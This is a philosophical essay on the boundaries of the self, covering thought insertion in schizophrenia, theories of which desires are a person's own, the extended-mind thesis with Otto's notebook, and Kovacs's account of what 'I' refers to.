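If you see a bruised arm in a mirror and mistake it for your own, you are right about the bruise but wrong about whose it is. It is hard to see how you could make this mistake about a thought. If you are directly aware of a thought about lunch, without inferring it from what someone says or does, it seems the thought must be yours. Philosophers call such judgements immune to error through misidentification, but Frith's patient seems to make exactly this error.

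Billon identifies a related assumption about experience, that a conscious thought always seems to the person who has it to be their own. The patient's report looks like a counterexample to this as well. Billon points out that some of these patients reason perfectly well, have the experience only now and then, and deny that they are speaking metaphorically, which makes the report harder to dismiss as meaningless.

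### Can someone own a thought without producing it?

Lynn Stephens and George Graham argue that "my thought" can mean either a thought that occurs in me or a thought that I produce. On their account, Frith's patient still has a sense of ownership, because the thought seems to occur in the patient's own mind, but has lost the sense of agency. "Not mine" then means "not my doing", and the patient hasn't misidentified whose mind the thought is in. Shaun Gallagher also holds that patients lose agency and keep ownership, but he thinks the loss is part of the experience itself, not a conclusion that patients reach by reflecting on it.

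But we produce very few of our thoughts deliberately. When a song comes into your head while you are washing up, you don't conclude that somebody put it there. Both accounts therefore need something more to distinguish inserted thoughts from ordinary unbidden ones.

Stephens and Graham imagine a young mother who believes she is caring and competent, and who finds the words "Bad mother" running through her mind. She recognises no attitude of her own that the words could express, so she has the impression that someone else is speaking to her. Their account implies that an unbidden thought feels like your own as long as it fits your view of yourself. Gallagher instead thinks that we always expect our thoughts in some faint and indefinite way, even the unbidden ones, and that inserted thoughts arrive without this expectation.

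Billon tests these explanations on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing thoughts that they try and fail to suppress. A loving parent may keep having the thought of harming her child. The thought conflicts with her view of herself, and she feels powerless to stop it. Yet she regards it as her own, which is why she fears that it reveals something terrible about her. About 90 per cent of people have had intrusive thoughts with similar content. People recovering from OCD still have the thoughts and regard them as their own, but they stop believing that the thoughts reveal their character.

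This is strong evidence against Stephens and Graham's explanation. One of Hoerl's patients provides the converse case, an inserted thought that he said fitted what he already suspected. Gallagher's explanation is harder to test, but it requires every ordinary thought to be slightly expected, and Billon sees no independent reason to believe this. It also has trouble with people who hear voices, an experience closely related to thought insertion. *Thought Insertion Clarified* (Ratcliffe and Wilkinson, 2015) cites a study in which 38 per cent of voice-hearers could start a voice themselves, so they must sometimes have expected it.

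Any account that relies only on agency faces a further problem. Some patients say that another person controls their thoughts but that the thoughts are still their own. If these patients lack a sense of agency and still claim ownership, patients who deny ownership must have lost something besides a sense of agency.

John Campbell proposes that a thought seems fully mine only if it also seems to come from my own lasting beliefs, desires and interests. He suggests that a mechanism in the brain normally keeps track of this and that it fails in schizophrenia. On this account, the song feels like yours because the mechanism still registers it as your product. Hoerl objects that we use the same mental machinery to work out what a friend would think, but we regard the results as the friend's thoughts. He adds that if the mechanism failed, we would expect a thought to seem irrelevant or irrational,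 and it isn't clear why the patient would wonder whose it was.

### Losing ownership as well

Bortolotti and Broome take the patients' denials more literally and hold that patients typically lack both ownership and authorship of inserted thoughts. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson quote them asking whether you can really own something from which you feel "radically alienated". On this account, you still ascribe the song to yourself even though you didn't deliberately produce it, whereas Frith's patient neither deliberately produces "Kill God" nor ascribes it to themselves. This describes the difference correctly but doesn't explain why the patient stops ascribing the thought to themselves.

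"Ownership" also has two senses, which Henriksen and colleagues take from Miri Albahari. Someone has *personal* ownership of a thought if they recognise it as theirs, and *perspectival* ownership if it is present to them as it is to nobody else. Frith's patient lacks personal ownership of the thought "Kill God" but has perspectival ownership of it. The thought is present in the patient's mind and not in Chris's, which is why it is so disturbing. Stephens and Graham can therefore be right that the patient still owns the thought in one sense, while Bortolotti and Broome are right that the patient does not own it in the other.

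Billon offers a more radical explanation, which distinguishes consciously feeling a thought from merely having easy and constant access to it. People with tinnitus have this sort of access to a ringing that seems to be inside their head and follows them everywhere, but they don't take the ringing to be one of their thoughts. Billon suggests that inserted thoughts are similar. The patient observes them, but there is nothing it is like to think them, so they don't feel like the patient's own. Ordinary unbidden thoughts and obsessive thoughts do feel like a person's own, because they are consciously felt.

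Billon's theory that inserted thoughts are not consciously felt would explain why patients compare them to pictures on a screen or pieces of information. It would also preserve the assumption that consciously felt thoughts always seem to be one's own. However, the main evidence that inserted thoughts lack this felt quality is that patients disown them, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Billon accepts that the theory needs support from careful interviews about what the experience is like.

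### Alien contents

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson think the debate has confused the act of thinking with the content of a thought. Frith's patient might be aware of Chris thinking inside the patient's own head, or only of a content, "Kill God", that seems to have come from elsewhere. They defend the second interpretation. They compare thought insertion with voices that people hear inside their heads, which often have little or no sound. In their questionnaire study, one person described such voices as "like thoughts, only they are not my own", and another placed the experience on a border between thinking and hearing. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson conclude that "hearing a voice" and "having an inserted thought" can be two descriptions of one experience.

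This makes the original puzzle much less serious. When a friend tells you that it is raining, you are aware of content that came from someone else, but you don't doubt that you are the one listening. *Authorship and Control over Thoughts* (2015) treats the thoughts we have from understanding another person's words as the clearest everyday example of thoughts we don't claim to have authored. If Frith's patient experiences "Kill God" in a similar way, the patient is right about who is having the experience but mistaken about what kind of experience it is, and immunity to misidentification doesn't rule out that mistake.

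On this view, the song in your head seems to be yours because you experience it as a thought and not as something like a perception, however little you did to produce it. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson suggest that anxiety can change this. Thoughts often take a moment to form, as when a vague sense that something is wrong becomes the realisation that you left your passport at home. Someone who dreads an insulting thought while it is forming may come to experience it as a threat from outside, like the next line of an abusive letter.

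They propose anxiety as an explanation for only some cases of thought insertion, and OCD shows that anxiety alone isn't enough to make a thought seem like someone else's. A parent with OCD who dreads the next thought of harming her child still regards that thought as her own. Their description of what an inserted thought is like is therefore more convincing than their explanation of how it arises.

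### A disturbance in the sense of self

Henriksen and colleagues examine what happens before thoughts begin to seem inserted. People who later develop schizophrenia often describe feeling cut off from their own experience for years beforehand. Their thoughts may at first seem distant. Then certain thoughts seem not to come from them, and they become increasingly convinced that these thoughts belong to someone else. Finally, they attribute the thoughts to a source. One patient saw his thoughts as images or subtitles and compared this to watching television from two metres away.

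On this account, all experience is given to someone in the first person, which Henriksen and colleagues call "for-me-ness". Thought insertion disturbs this feature without removing it. They compare this to red syrup in a glass of water, which colours all of the water but leaves it water. The account implies that a song that comes into your head unbidden feels like yours because your relation to your experience as a whole is intact. That relation is presumably also intact in most people with OCD, which would explain why their intrusive thoughts frighten them without seeming to be anyone else's.

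Henriksen and colleagues also reject Billon's rule that we should take patients at their word about whether a thought seems to be theirs. One of their examples is a woman who denied hearing voices because she was sure the voices belonged to real people on the other side of the world. Her answer was sincere, but a psychiatrist would have misunderstood it. A philosopher could similarly misunderstand a patient who says "This thought is not mine."

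Their account fits the evidence on OCD best and has the advantage of drawing on the whole course of the illness. But if the disturbance affects all of a person's experience, we need another reason why only some thoughts seem inserted. Patients can usually tell those thoughts from their own. Anxiety about particular contents might be that reason, so Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's proposal could work better as an addition to this account than on its own.

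Hoerl's own suggestion is about what people do with a thought once they have it. He compares two studies in which people knew that one jar held, for example, 85 pink beads and 15 green ones, and another held the reverse. They saw beads from one jar and could ask for as many as they liked before deciding which jar they came from.

| Study | Group | Average number of beads before deciding |
|---|---|---|
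| 1976 | Obsessional patients | 8.86 |
| 1976 | Comparison group | 4.8 |
| 1991 | Patients with schizophrenia | 2.38 |
| 1991 | Comparison group | 5.38 |

Hoerl suggests that obsessional patients can't dismiss a possibility, but it remains theirs to consider. Patients with schizophrenia may find a question settled without having settled it, so the answer seems to come from outside. An unbidden thought would then be yours if you could still consider it, question it and use it to make up your mind. Hoerl admits that the bead task tests only reasoning about probabilities. The suggestion also fits beliefs better than a thought like "Kill God", which doesn't answer any question.

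### The unwilling addict

Hoerl and others draw on Harry Frankfurt, who wrote in 1976 that a thought occurring in my mind "may or may not be something that I think". Frankfurt was mainly interested in desires. His best-known example, from 1971, is an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug and also wants not to take it. These are first-order desires, because they are desires to do or not do something. He also has a second-order desire about these two. He wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a volition.

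Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug even though he does not want his craving to move him. Frankfurt says the addict can meaningfully claim that what moved him was "a force other than his own" (quoted in Pomona College's notes on the article). The craving is in his mind, but it is external to him in the sense that he has sided against it. Frankfurt holds that he is not morally responsible for taking the drug. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad to be moved by it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that neither man controls what he does, so any difference in their responsibility must come from how far their actions express who they are.

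Frankfurt calls a being with no second-order volitions a wanton and holds that wantons are not persons. Peeters notes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that this could exclude people with dementia from personhood. It is better to use Frankfurt's theory only to explain which desires are someone's own when they can reflect on those desires, and to leave aside who counts as a person.

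### Why should a higher-order desire speak for anyone?

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that a second-order volition is only another desire, so adding it to a conflict may simply "increase the number of contenders". Suppose the addict comes to see his wish to abstain as a relic of a strict upbringing and wants to be free of that wish too. We could ask which of his second-order desires he wants to prevail, but the same question would then arise about his third-order desires, and so on without end.

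Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and replied that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with a desire, which means deciding that no further question needs an answer. Watson thinks this is either arbitrary or an admission that commitment, rather than the order of the desire, makes a desire someone's own. If commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. When we deliberate, we usually ask what is worth doing, not which of our desires we want to act on.

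Frankfurt later compared committing decisively to a desire with checking a sum. Someone who has checked a sum carefully can stop checking without being arbitrary, because they have no reason to expect a different answer. He came to describe a person as wholehearted if they are satisfied with what they want, meaning they have no active interest in changing it. Satisfaction is not another desire, so it doesn't need the support of a still higher one.

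This stops the regress. But exhaustion or indoctrination can also make people lose interest in changing, and it isn't clear why a desire should count as their own just because they no longer resist it. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) also argues that the satisfaction account contradicts some of Frankfurt's earlier insights.

### Watson's appeal to values

Watson looks for the answer in what people value. Someone may desire a thing without thinking it good in any way. His examples include a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a losing squash player who wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother places no value on drowning the baby, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

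A person can also have a lasting desire for something he sees no good in. Watson's example is a man who believes that his sexual desires are the devil's work. Because this man sees no good in what he desires, he doesn't think that he is giving anything up by abstaining, unlike a celibate man who thinks that sex is good but that another life would be better for him.

Watson defines a person's values as the aims and principles they would, in a calm and honest moment, put forward as part of a good and defensible life. These values make up the person's standpoint. A person can reject some of them only by relying on others, and anyone who rejected all of them at once would have no standpoint left. This gives Watson a better reason than Frankfurt had for stopping the regress of desires about desires. A value is a person's own because it is among the judgements they use to assess their desires,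 not because they have a further desire about it.

It can be hard to tell what those judgements are. Watson notes that a strong desire may temporarily make its object seem worthwhile, and that an upbringing can leave someone with an aversion to divorce that they no longer think justified. People also accept some desires without valuing them. A man may see nothing good in his grudge against a cousin and still be content to keep it. Holton (2009), in *Identification*, takes Frankfurt to mean this sort of acceptance, which doesn't require endorsement. By Frankfurt's test the grudge may well be the man's own, while by Watson's it isn't. Frankfurt's verdict seems more accurate here, because telling his cousin that he had never valued the grudge would be a poor excuse.

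### Two tests

Watson's account gives the right answer for the parent with OCD. She sees nothing good in harming her child, so the thought doesn't count as her own, however often it returns. In many cases it isn't even a desire, and its persistence isn't evidence that she wants to do what she imagines.

Frankfurt's account has more trouble with her case. He remarked that common sense and "a saving fatigue" normally keep people from questioning their desires forever. The parent may lack this protection. She asks whether she really rejects the thought, then whether she rejected it firmly enough, much as the obsessional patients kept asking for more beads. Her wish to protect her child is plainly hers, and it explains why the thought distresses her so much. But if a desire were hers only once she was satisfied with it, her endless doubt might imply that even this wish was not fully hers.

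The second test is a desire that someone disowns but often acts on. Suppose Ruth hates the temper she has had since the crash. She shouts at her sister, says afterwards that it wasn't really her, and shouts again the next day. Frankfurt's theory makes the urge external to her if she wholeheartedly wants not to act on it, and Watson's does the same if she sees nothing good in shouting. Both theories seem to make it too easy for her to disown a fault.

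Watson holds that real values must have a considerable influence on what someone does, which gives us a partial check on Ruth's claim to value patience. If she apologises, leaves the room when she feels angry and asks her doctors for help, we have good reason to believe her. If she does none of these things, we should doubt that she values patience as much as she claims.

Even if we believe Ruth, she is still short-tempered. Mackenzie and Poltera similarly argued that the man who never noticed his hostility to his brother could have that hostility as a central part of who he was without endorsing it. What Ruth identifies with can show what she stands for, but the characterization question also covers traits she would rather not have.

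Frankfurt's word "external" is best understood as a claim about which desires have the authority to represent where a person stands. Ruth's urge is still part of her mind after she disowns it. Otherwise, the urge would leave her mind each time she regretted her temper and return whenever she decided that her sister had deserved it.

### Three senses of "my thought"

"My thought" can mean a thought that occurs in my mind, one I produced by working it out or choosing to think it, or one that represents me because I endorse it. The same distinctions apply to desires.

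| Thought or desire | Occurs in the person's mind? | Did the person produce it? | Does it speak for the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a sum someone has just worked out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sudden realisation about a forgotten passport | Yes | No | Yes |
| A lawyer's argument for a client she believes is guilty | Yes | Yes | No |
| A song stuck in someone's head | Yes | No | No |
| A loving parent's obsessive thought of harming her child | Yes | No | No |
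| The unwilling addict's craving | Yes | No | No |
| "Kill God", as Frith's patient experiences it | Yes | No | Apparently not |

The three questions have the same answers for the obsessive thought and for "Kill God", so those answers don't explain why only Frith's patient attributes the thought to someone else. The two thoughts seem different to the people who have them, and an account based only on a lack of agency leaves out that difference.

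The table also shows that Frith's patient could be partly right. The patient probably didn't produce the thought through deliberate thinking, and may reject everything it stands for. But Chris didn't produce it either, and it occurred only in the patient's mind. In that sense the thought was the patient's, however alien it felt, just as A.R.'s arm was hers.

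## Can a notebook or a phone be part of a person?

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that some of our beliefs are partly outside our heads, in things like notebooks. They conclude that people can extend beyond their skin too. Most people would assume instead that if the thought "Kill God" was in the mind of Frith's patient, it was also in the patient's head.

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Imagining a shape turned through 90 degrees takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, and players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Using the implant would clearly be part of the player's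 thinking, and the button seems to differ from the implant only in being outside the head.

This suggests what philosophers call the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job we would readily count as thinking if it were done inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, explains that the principle is best understood as a warning against assuming that minds stop at the skull, not as a direct argument that they extend beyond it.

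### Inga and Otto

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed this about the museum before she thought about it, just as we believe most things without having them in mind. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto, like Inga, already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street, and that his belief was partly in the notebook.

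Clark and Chalmers object to saying that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, though this may seem more natural. They argue that it adds a needless step to the explanation of nearly everything he does, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's walk by what she believes about her memory.

Clark and Chalmers also think the remaining differences between Otto and Inga are shallow. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also forget the address if she got drunk. Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower, but a temporary gap in access doesn't end a belief, since Inga keeps hers while she sleeps. Otto has to read the address, but the robot in *The Terminator* also sees the information it recalls displayed in front of it, and we would still call that memory.

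Four features make Otto's notebook a good candidate for part of his mind:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth, since people may have beliefs that they never consciously accepted.

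Suppose Ruth's phone contains a message from her lost year promising to lend her sister money. She meant it when she wrote it, so the message has the fourth feature. But if her sister asks about the promise, Ruth will say she doesn't know of one, and Clark and Chalmers treat such answers as a sign that the information isn't among a person's beliefs. Even if she came to rely on her phone as Otto relies on his notebook, she would believe she had made the promise, but she still wouldn't remember making it.

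### Does using a tool make it part of your mind?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of confusing what affects a process with what the process consists of. To illustrate, they ask why the pencil thought that two and two make four, and answer on Clark's behalf, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." The nerves that make a muscle contract interact closely with it, but they are not part of the muscle.

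The inference they describe is bad, but Clark and Chalmers don't need it. They argue that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and that the address in the notebook plays that role for Otto. His constant use of the notebook matters because an entry he never consulted couldn't guide what he did. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits this fallacy. They think the argument leaves open when thinking spreads across a whole system, and suggest that it does so only if the system takes responsibility for what it represents.

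Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa make a better objection, that the notebook doesn't do what a memory does. They propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning doesn't come from convention. The words "53rd Street" mean something only because people share a written language, whereas nobody agreed on what Inga's brain states should mean. However, Adams and Aizawa don't require every part of a thought process to have this kind of meaning, so Otto and his notebook might qualify together because Otto's brain is part of the pair.

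Adams and Aizawa also argue that human memory follows its own psychological laws. For example, people who memorise a list tend to remember the beginning and end best, while notebooks show no such pattern. Clark replies that a more general account of storing and retrieving information might cover both. They answer that DVD players also process information, but very differently from brains.

The main issue is therefore how much the notebook has to resemble human memory. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, point out that a Martian with a silicon memory would still have a memory. If the Martian remembered the middle of a list best, we would hardly conclude that it had no beliefs. So the exact patterns of human recall can't be essential, but a looser standard would count more things as memory.

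### Do you believe everything you can look up?

Someone with a phone can find the population of Peru in seconds and will probably trust the answer. If easy access and trust are enough for something to count as a belief, they believed the answer before they looked it up, along with millions of other facts they have never come across. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat.

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would usually fail their conditions unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many more people fit that description now. In *Why does mobile theft feel so personal*, Warburton reports the philosopher Ned Block's joke that the thesis was false when it was published but has since become true because of phones. This wider reliance on technology also makes the problem of bloat more serious.

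The fourth condition would solve this problem, because the person with the phone never accepted any figure for Peru's population. But Inga could still believe that the museum was at its address even if she had picked up the address from a poster without noticing. If we require past acceptance for information in notebooks but not for information in brains, we treat the two differently because of where they are, which violates the parity principle.

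Carter and Palermos use a stricter test, on which a device is part of someone's thinking only if the two continuously affect each other. Paper used for a long calculation passes, because each line the person writes changes what they do next. A shopping list fails, because it is only there to be read. The test excludes the population of Peru, but it seems to exclude Otto's address as well. Carter and Palermos suggest that someone in the seventeenth century who carried a quill and paper everywhere might have had an extended memory, but an address stored in those papers seems no different from a shopping list.

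The test may still include too much, because a driver and a car continuously affect each other, and so do two friends in conversation. *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* (Ruiz Rivera, 2026) argues that the test is open to a new version of the bloat objection and conflicts with the common assumption that some thinking takes place entirely in the brain.

The case for extended thinking is therefore stronger for the calculation than for Otto's belief about the museum. Clark and Chalmers say they are recommending how we ought to use the word "belief", and people who find the recommendation useful for explaining Otto's behaviour can accept it without believing that the notebook is part of him.

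### From an extended mind to an extended person

Clark and Chalmers go further and say that Otto himself extends into his notebook. They argue that our stored beliefs are part of who we are, and that some of Otto's are in the notebook. To leave the notebook out, we would have to "shrink the self" to whatever someone is conscious of at the moment. Brie Gertler thinks the underlying dispute is about whether only conscious states define the self or stored ones do too.

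Olson, in *The Extended Self*, replies that an extended person doesn't follow from an extended mind unless thinking beings are literally bundles of mental states. If Otto is such a bundle, his beliefs are parts of him, and anything that is part of a belief, such as the notebook entry, is also part of him. But if Otto is an organism, his beliefs are states he is in, not parts of him. A tango takes two people, but neither dancer is part of the other. Otto's believing something could likewise involve a notebook that isn't part of him.

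An extended Otto would also be a strange object. The notebook's cover would be part of him, and whenever he left the notebook in another room, he would be in two rooms at once. This is possible, since a stereo can have its remote control in another room. But anyone who met Otto without his notebook would naturally think they had met all of him.

Baker (2009), in *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis*, rejects the choice between shrinking Otto and extending him into the world, and holds that the person is Otto, who uses the notebook. Otto and his notebook may form a system, but Baker thinks the system is no more a person than a group of colleagues brainstorming is.

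Baker allows the mechanisms behind a person's mental life to have artificial parts. A cochlear implant, for example, lets many deaf people hear by electrically stimulating the hearing nerve. Baker even thinks that minds might someday depend entirely on artificial mechanisms. But these mechanisms must work with the person's other internal parts, and the mind still belongs to a person who doesn't extend beyond their body. Someone with a cochlear implant simply hears, without having to consult the device as Otto consults his notebook.

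This is a better place to draw the line than the skin. A cochlear implant normally includes a sound processor worn outside the head, and a chip inside Otto's skull would still seem to be a tool if he had to read it like a page. A brain-computer interface could fall on either side, depending on how it worked. But to show that the outer part of the implant is part of the person, we need an account of bodily parthood as well as Baker's distinction, and on the Life Account even a steel hip isn't part of the body.

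Harris offers another argument against the extended person. Once Otto starts using his notebook, there is the man and, supposedly, a larger being made up of the man and the notebook. Both are continuous with the earlier Otto. If continuity preserves a person only when it doesn't branch, the larger being can't be Otto. Harris accepts that on Parfit's criterion the man isn't the earlier Otto either, so Otto would cease to exist because he started using a notebook. That result is a good reason to doubt that there was ever a second candidate for being Otto. If the man and his notebook are only a system, as Baker thinks, no branching occurs.

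### Relational selves

Some feminist and communitarian philosophers expand the self in another way, holding that a person's relationships and social position can be part of who they are and not merely influences on them. *The embodied, relational self* (2022) argues that, despite its apparent similarity to the extended mind, this theory moves the boundary of the self to a different place.

| Example | Part of an extended mind? | Part of a relational self? |
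|---|---|---|
| The pen and paper a student uses for long division | Yes, if close interaction is enough | Not unless they matter in her life |
| A trusted notebook of shopping lists | Yes, on Clark and Chalmers's conditions | No, if its owner would be much the same without it |
| Being the child of a man who died before one was born | No | Yes, if it helps define the person |
| The familiar home of someone with Alzheimer's who relies on it to remember things | Yes | Their relation to it may be |

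The third case is the clearest. The child can't interact with the dead father or change whose child they are, but being his child may still be central to who they are. The shopping lists are the opposite, because their owner interacts with them all the time and would hardly be a different person without them.

The theories also use "part" differently. Something is part of an extended mind if it belongs to the physical system that does the thinking. It is part of a relational self if it helps make someone the particular person they are. *The embodied, relational self* treats this as a question about numerical identity as well, but its examples mostly concern characterization. Being someone's child can be important to who Ruth is without having a location, so we can't use it to determine where she ends.

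### Is breaking someone's phone an assault?

Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Carter and Palermos develop this into an argument:

1. Deliberately harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties is a personal assault.
2. If the theory of extended cognition is true, devices can be part of what makes up our mental faculties when they are suitably integrated with us.
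3. So if the theory is true, deliberately damaging such a device is plausibly a personal assault.

Carter and Palermos compare two people whose laptops a hacker disables. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years adapting it to the way he thinks and works. They believe only the second owner has been assaulted. They also discuss Neil Harbisson, an artist born unable to see colours, who has a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. At a demonstration in 2012, police who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos think that if the police had damaged the device and scrambled the colours he hears, this would have been an assault even if his body was unharmed.

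The first premise is about parts of a person, but the second is only about what makes up a person's faculties. The conclusion doesn't follow without a step from an extended mind to an extended person. Carter and Palermos could change the first premise to cover anything that makes up someone's faculties, but it would be much less obvious. They count telescopes as possible parts of our thinking, so with that change, smashing an astronomer's favourite telescope might be an assault on the astronomer.

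Ruiz Rivera objects that, as a moral claim, extended assault is either a new name for something we already recognise or depends on the mistaken belief that the right not to be assaulted protects people more strongly than the right not to have their property damaged. The objection is convincing in Otto's case. Burning his only notebook would be far worse than lightly shoving him in a queue, and his loss is enough to explain why. The second laptop owner also loses more than the first, whether or not the laptop is part of him. Harbisson's case adds little, because pulling at something attached to his skull is already an assault on him.

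Ruiz Rivera also argues that the extended mind can't provide a reliable basis for legal protection. Palermos has since extended the argument to mental privacy and mental integrity in a 2025 book, *Cyborg Rights*. In *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, Capriati (2026) warns that this could lead us to treat different things as the same. Accepting the extended mind doesn't require that. Buller (2011) argues that the boundary of skin and skull could still matter morally even if minds extend into the world. A thief who takes Otto's notebook from a table seriously harms him without touching him, while a surgeon who operates on him without consent violates his body even if his memory is unaffected.

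## Can people set their own boundaries by how they think of themselves?

Otto could think of his notebook as part of himself, and another man could think of his left leg as no part of him. Conventionalists about persons believe that thinking so sometimes makes it so, though most people would disagree. *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* (2024) defines conventionalism as the claim that personal identity depends in some sense on our beliefs, desires, social practices or use of language. David Kovacs applies this idea to the parts of the body, in an argument that starts with a puzzle about noses.

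### All of Ruth except her nose

All of Ruth except her nose is an overlapper, like Theon, who was all of Dion except one foot. It includes Ruth's whole brain, so it apparently thinks whatever she thinks. When Ruth thinks "I have a nose", the overlapper seems to think the same thing about itself, and it is wrong. Everything seems the same to it as to her, so how can Ruth know that she isn't the one making the mistake?

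In *Self-made People*, Kovacs distinguishes the puzzle of how Ruth knows she has a nose from the question of whether the overlapper is a person. Even if Ruth knew that she was a person, she would still have to rule out being a person without a nose. The puzzle also differs from the Problem of the Many, which concerns the blurred edges of things like people and chairs, because Ruth could be wrong about having a nose even if her edges were sharp.

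Some philosophers look for a deep difference between people and their overlappers. Burke denies that overlappers think, and Carmichael denies that leftovers such as Theon exist. Kovacs points out that denying the leftovers isn't enough, because Ruth's head also contains her brain, and it is much harder to deny that she has a head. He thinks there is no deep difference, and that the thing that includes Ruth's nose is special only because it best fits her thoughts about herself.

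### "I" and "here"

Suppose you see your cup on the table next to your chair and say, "The cup is here." "Here" has to include where you are sitting, but it could also cover the table, the room or the whole house. Your statement is true because the area you had in mind included the table. This freedom has limits, since you couldn't use "here" for a table thousands of miles away.

Philosophers usually think that "I" leaves no such freedom, because it simply refers to the speaker. But if overlappers can think and speak, there are many speakers wherever one person is talking. Kovacs concludes that "I" works much like "here". His self-making view gives a procedure for finding what it refers to:

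1. Collect the "I"-thoughts that occur in one place, such as "I have a nose".
2. List the candidates, which must include the parts needed to think those thoughts. A headless torso is not a candidate.
3. Set aside any thought that rests on ignorance of facts that we can state without using "I", such as how many arms are attached to the body in the chair.
4. "I" refers to the candidate that makes the remaining thoughts true, or to the one that comes closest.

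The third step deals with people who are misinformed. If a man hallucinates that someone has chopped off his right arm, he thinks "I have no right arm". Without the exception, this thought would count in favour of an overlapper that lacks the arm. But the man doesn't know that a healthy arm is still attached to his shoulder, so the thought doesn't count.

Kovacs combines this procedure with a version of Noonan's rule that "I" refers only to people. When the noseless overlapper thinks "I have a nose", it is thinking about Ruth, so its thought is true. Ruth can therefore know that she has a nose without knowing of any deep difference between herself and the overlapper.

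To see how the scoring works, suppose that Ruth weighs 60 kilograms and that everything except her left leg weighs about 50.

| Ruth's thought | The whole human being | Everything except the nose | Everything except the left leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a nose" | True | False | True |
| "I have two arms" | True | True | True |
| "I have a left leg" | True | True | False |
| "I weigh about 60 kilograms" | True | True | False |
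| True thoughts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The whole human being is the best candidate, so Ruth's "I" refers to it. She doesn't need a belief about each part of herself for that part to belong to her. She has never thought about any particular electron in her left leg, but the electron is part of the leg and the leg is part of her.

Two candidates for what "I" refers to can tie when they differ only in something nobody has a belief about, such as an electron at the tip of a hair that is about to fall out. It may then be unsettled whether "I" includes the electron. Kovacs accepts this, because the puzzle was only how we avoid large mistakes about our boundaries.

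He is also open to the idea that artificial limbs and organs are parts of people who think of them that way. Ruth's steel hip could then be part of her even if the Life Account is right that it isn't part of the organism, because her "I" could refer to something larger than the organism. This requires the organism and the hip to make up an object together, and accepting such an object takes a more permissive theory of what exists than accepting overlappers does.

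### Could someone be right to disown a leg?

Suppose a man sincerely thinks "I don't have a left leg", though he can see and feel the leg and knows that it is attached and healthy. Kovacs argues that this man isn't like the one who hallucinated, because he isn't ignorant of any fact about the leg. His evidence shows that there is a human being with two legs where he is, and also something that includes all of that human being except the left leg, but it doesn't show which of them he is. So if the smaller thing fits his thoughts better, "I" refers to it, and he is neither mistaken nor irrational.

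Noonan's rule then implies that the smaller thing is a person and the whole human being is not. Kovacs says that people like this man already have the right body but are "surrounded by the wrong accessories". He admits that many people who want an amputation may accept that the limb is theirs, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them. It probably doesn't apply to A.R. either, because we can state her mistake about whose arm it was without using "I".

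The scoring is complicated even for the man who disowns his leg. If he has Ruth's other three thoughts, including the one about weighing 60 kilograms, the whole human being and the smaller thing each make three of his four thoughts true. For the smaller thing to score higher, he would have to subtract the weight of the leg, and probably revise his height and shoe size too. Kovacs considers only people whose beliefs about their parts are consistent, and says that in other cases the more central belief should count for more. Few people who disown a limb are likely to have worked out all these consequences.

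Madden objects that anything that understands self-reference should be able to refer to itself, including overlappers. Kovacs replies that overlappers may well be able to refer to themselves, but not by thinking "I". Madden and Olson also suggest that the noseless overlapper could falsely believe that it has a nose, even if it can't put this belief into words. Kovacs answers that when Ruth thinks "I have a nose", she and her overlappers share a single thought, so it can't be about her and also about each of them. This is a good reply, since they also share the brain that produces the thought.

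According to Kovacs, the man is using "I" with its ordinary meaning, not a private one, just as two people mean the same thing by "here" when one is talking about a room and the other about a house.

However, the comparison with "here" also makes the result less surprising. The man and his doctor can agree about the leg's nerves, its blood supply and what the man feels in it, and disagree only about what his "I" refers to. If he later disowned his right leg instead, his "I" would change from referring to everything except the left leg to referring to everything except the right, but neither leg would have joined or left anything. This avoids the absurd conclusion that a leg stops being part of a body when its owner changes his mind, but it also means his boundary matters much less than he may have thought.

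### Surviving because you expect to

Robert Nozick applied a similar idea to persistence in 1981. *Realism About Personal Identity Over Time* (Merricks 2001) quotes him as saying that people's identity through time is "partially determined by their own conception of themselves", which may differ from one person to another.

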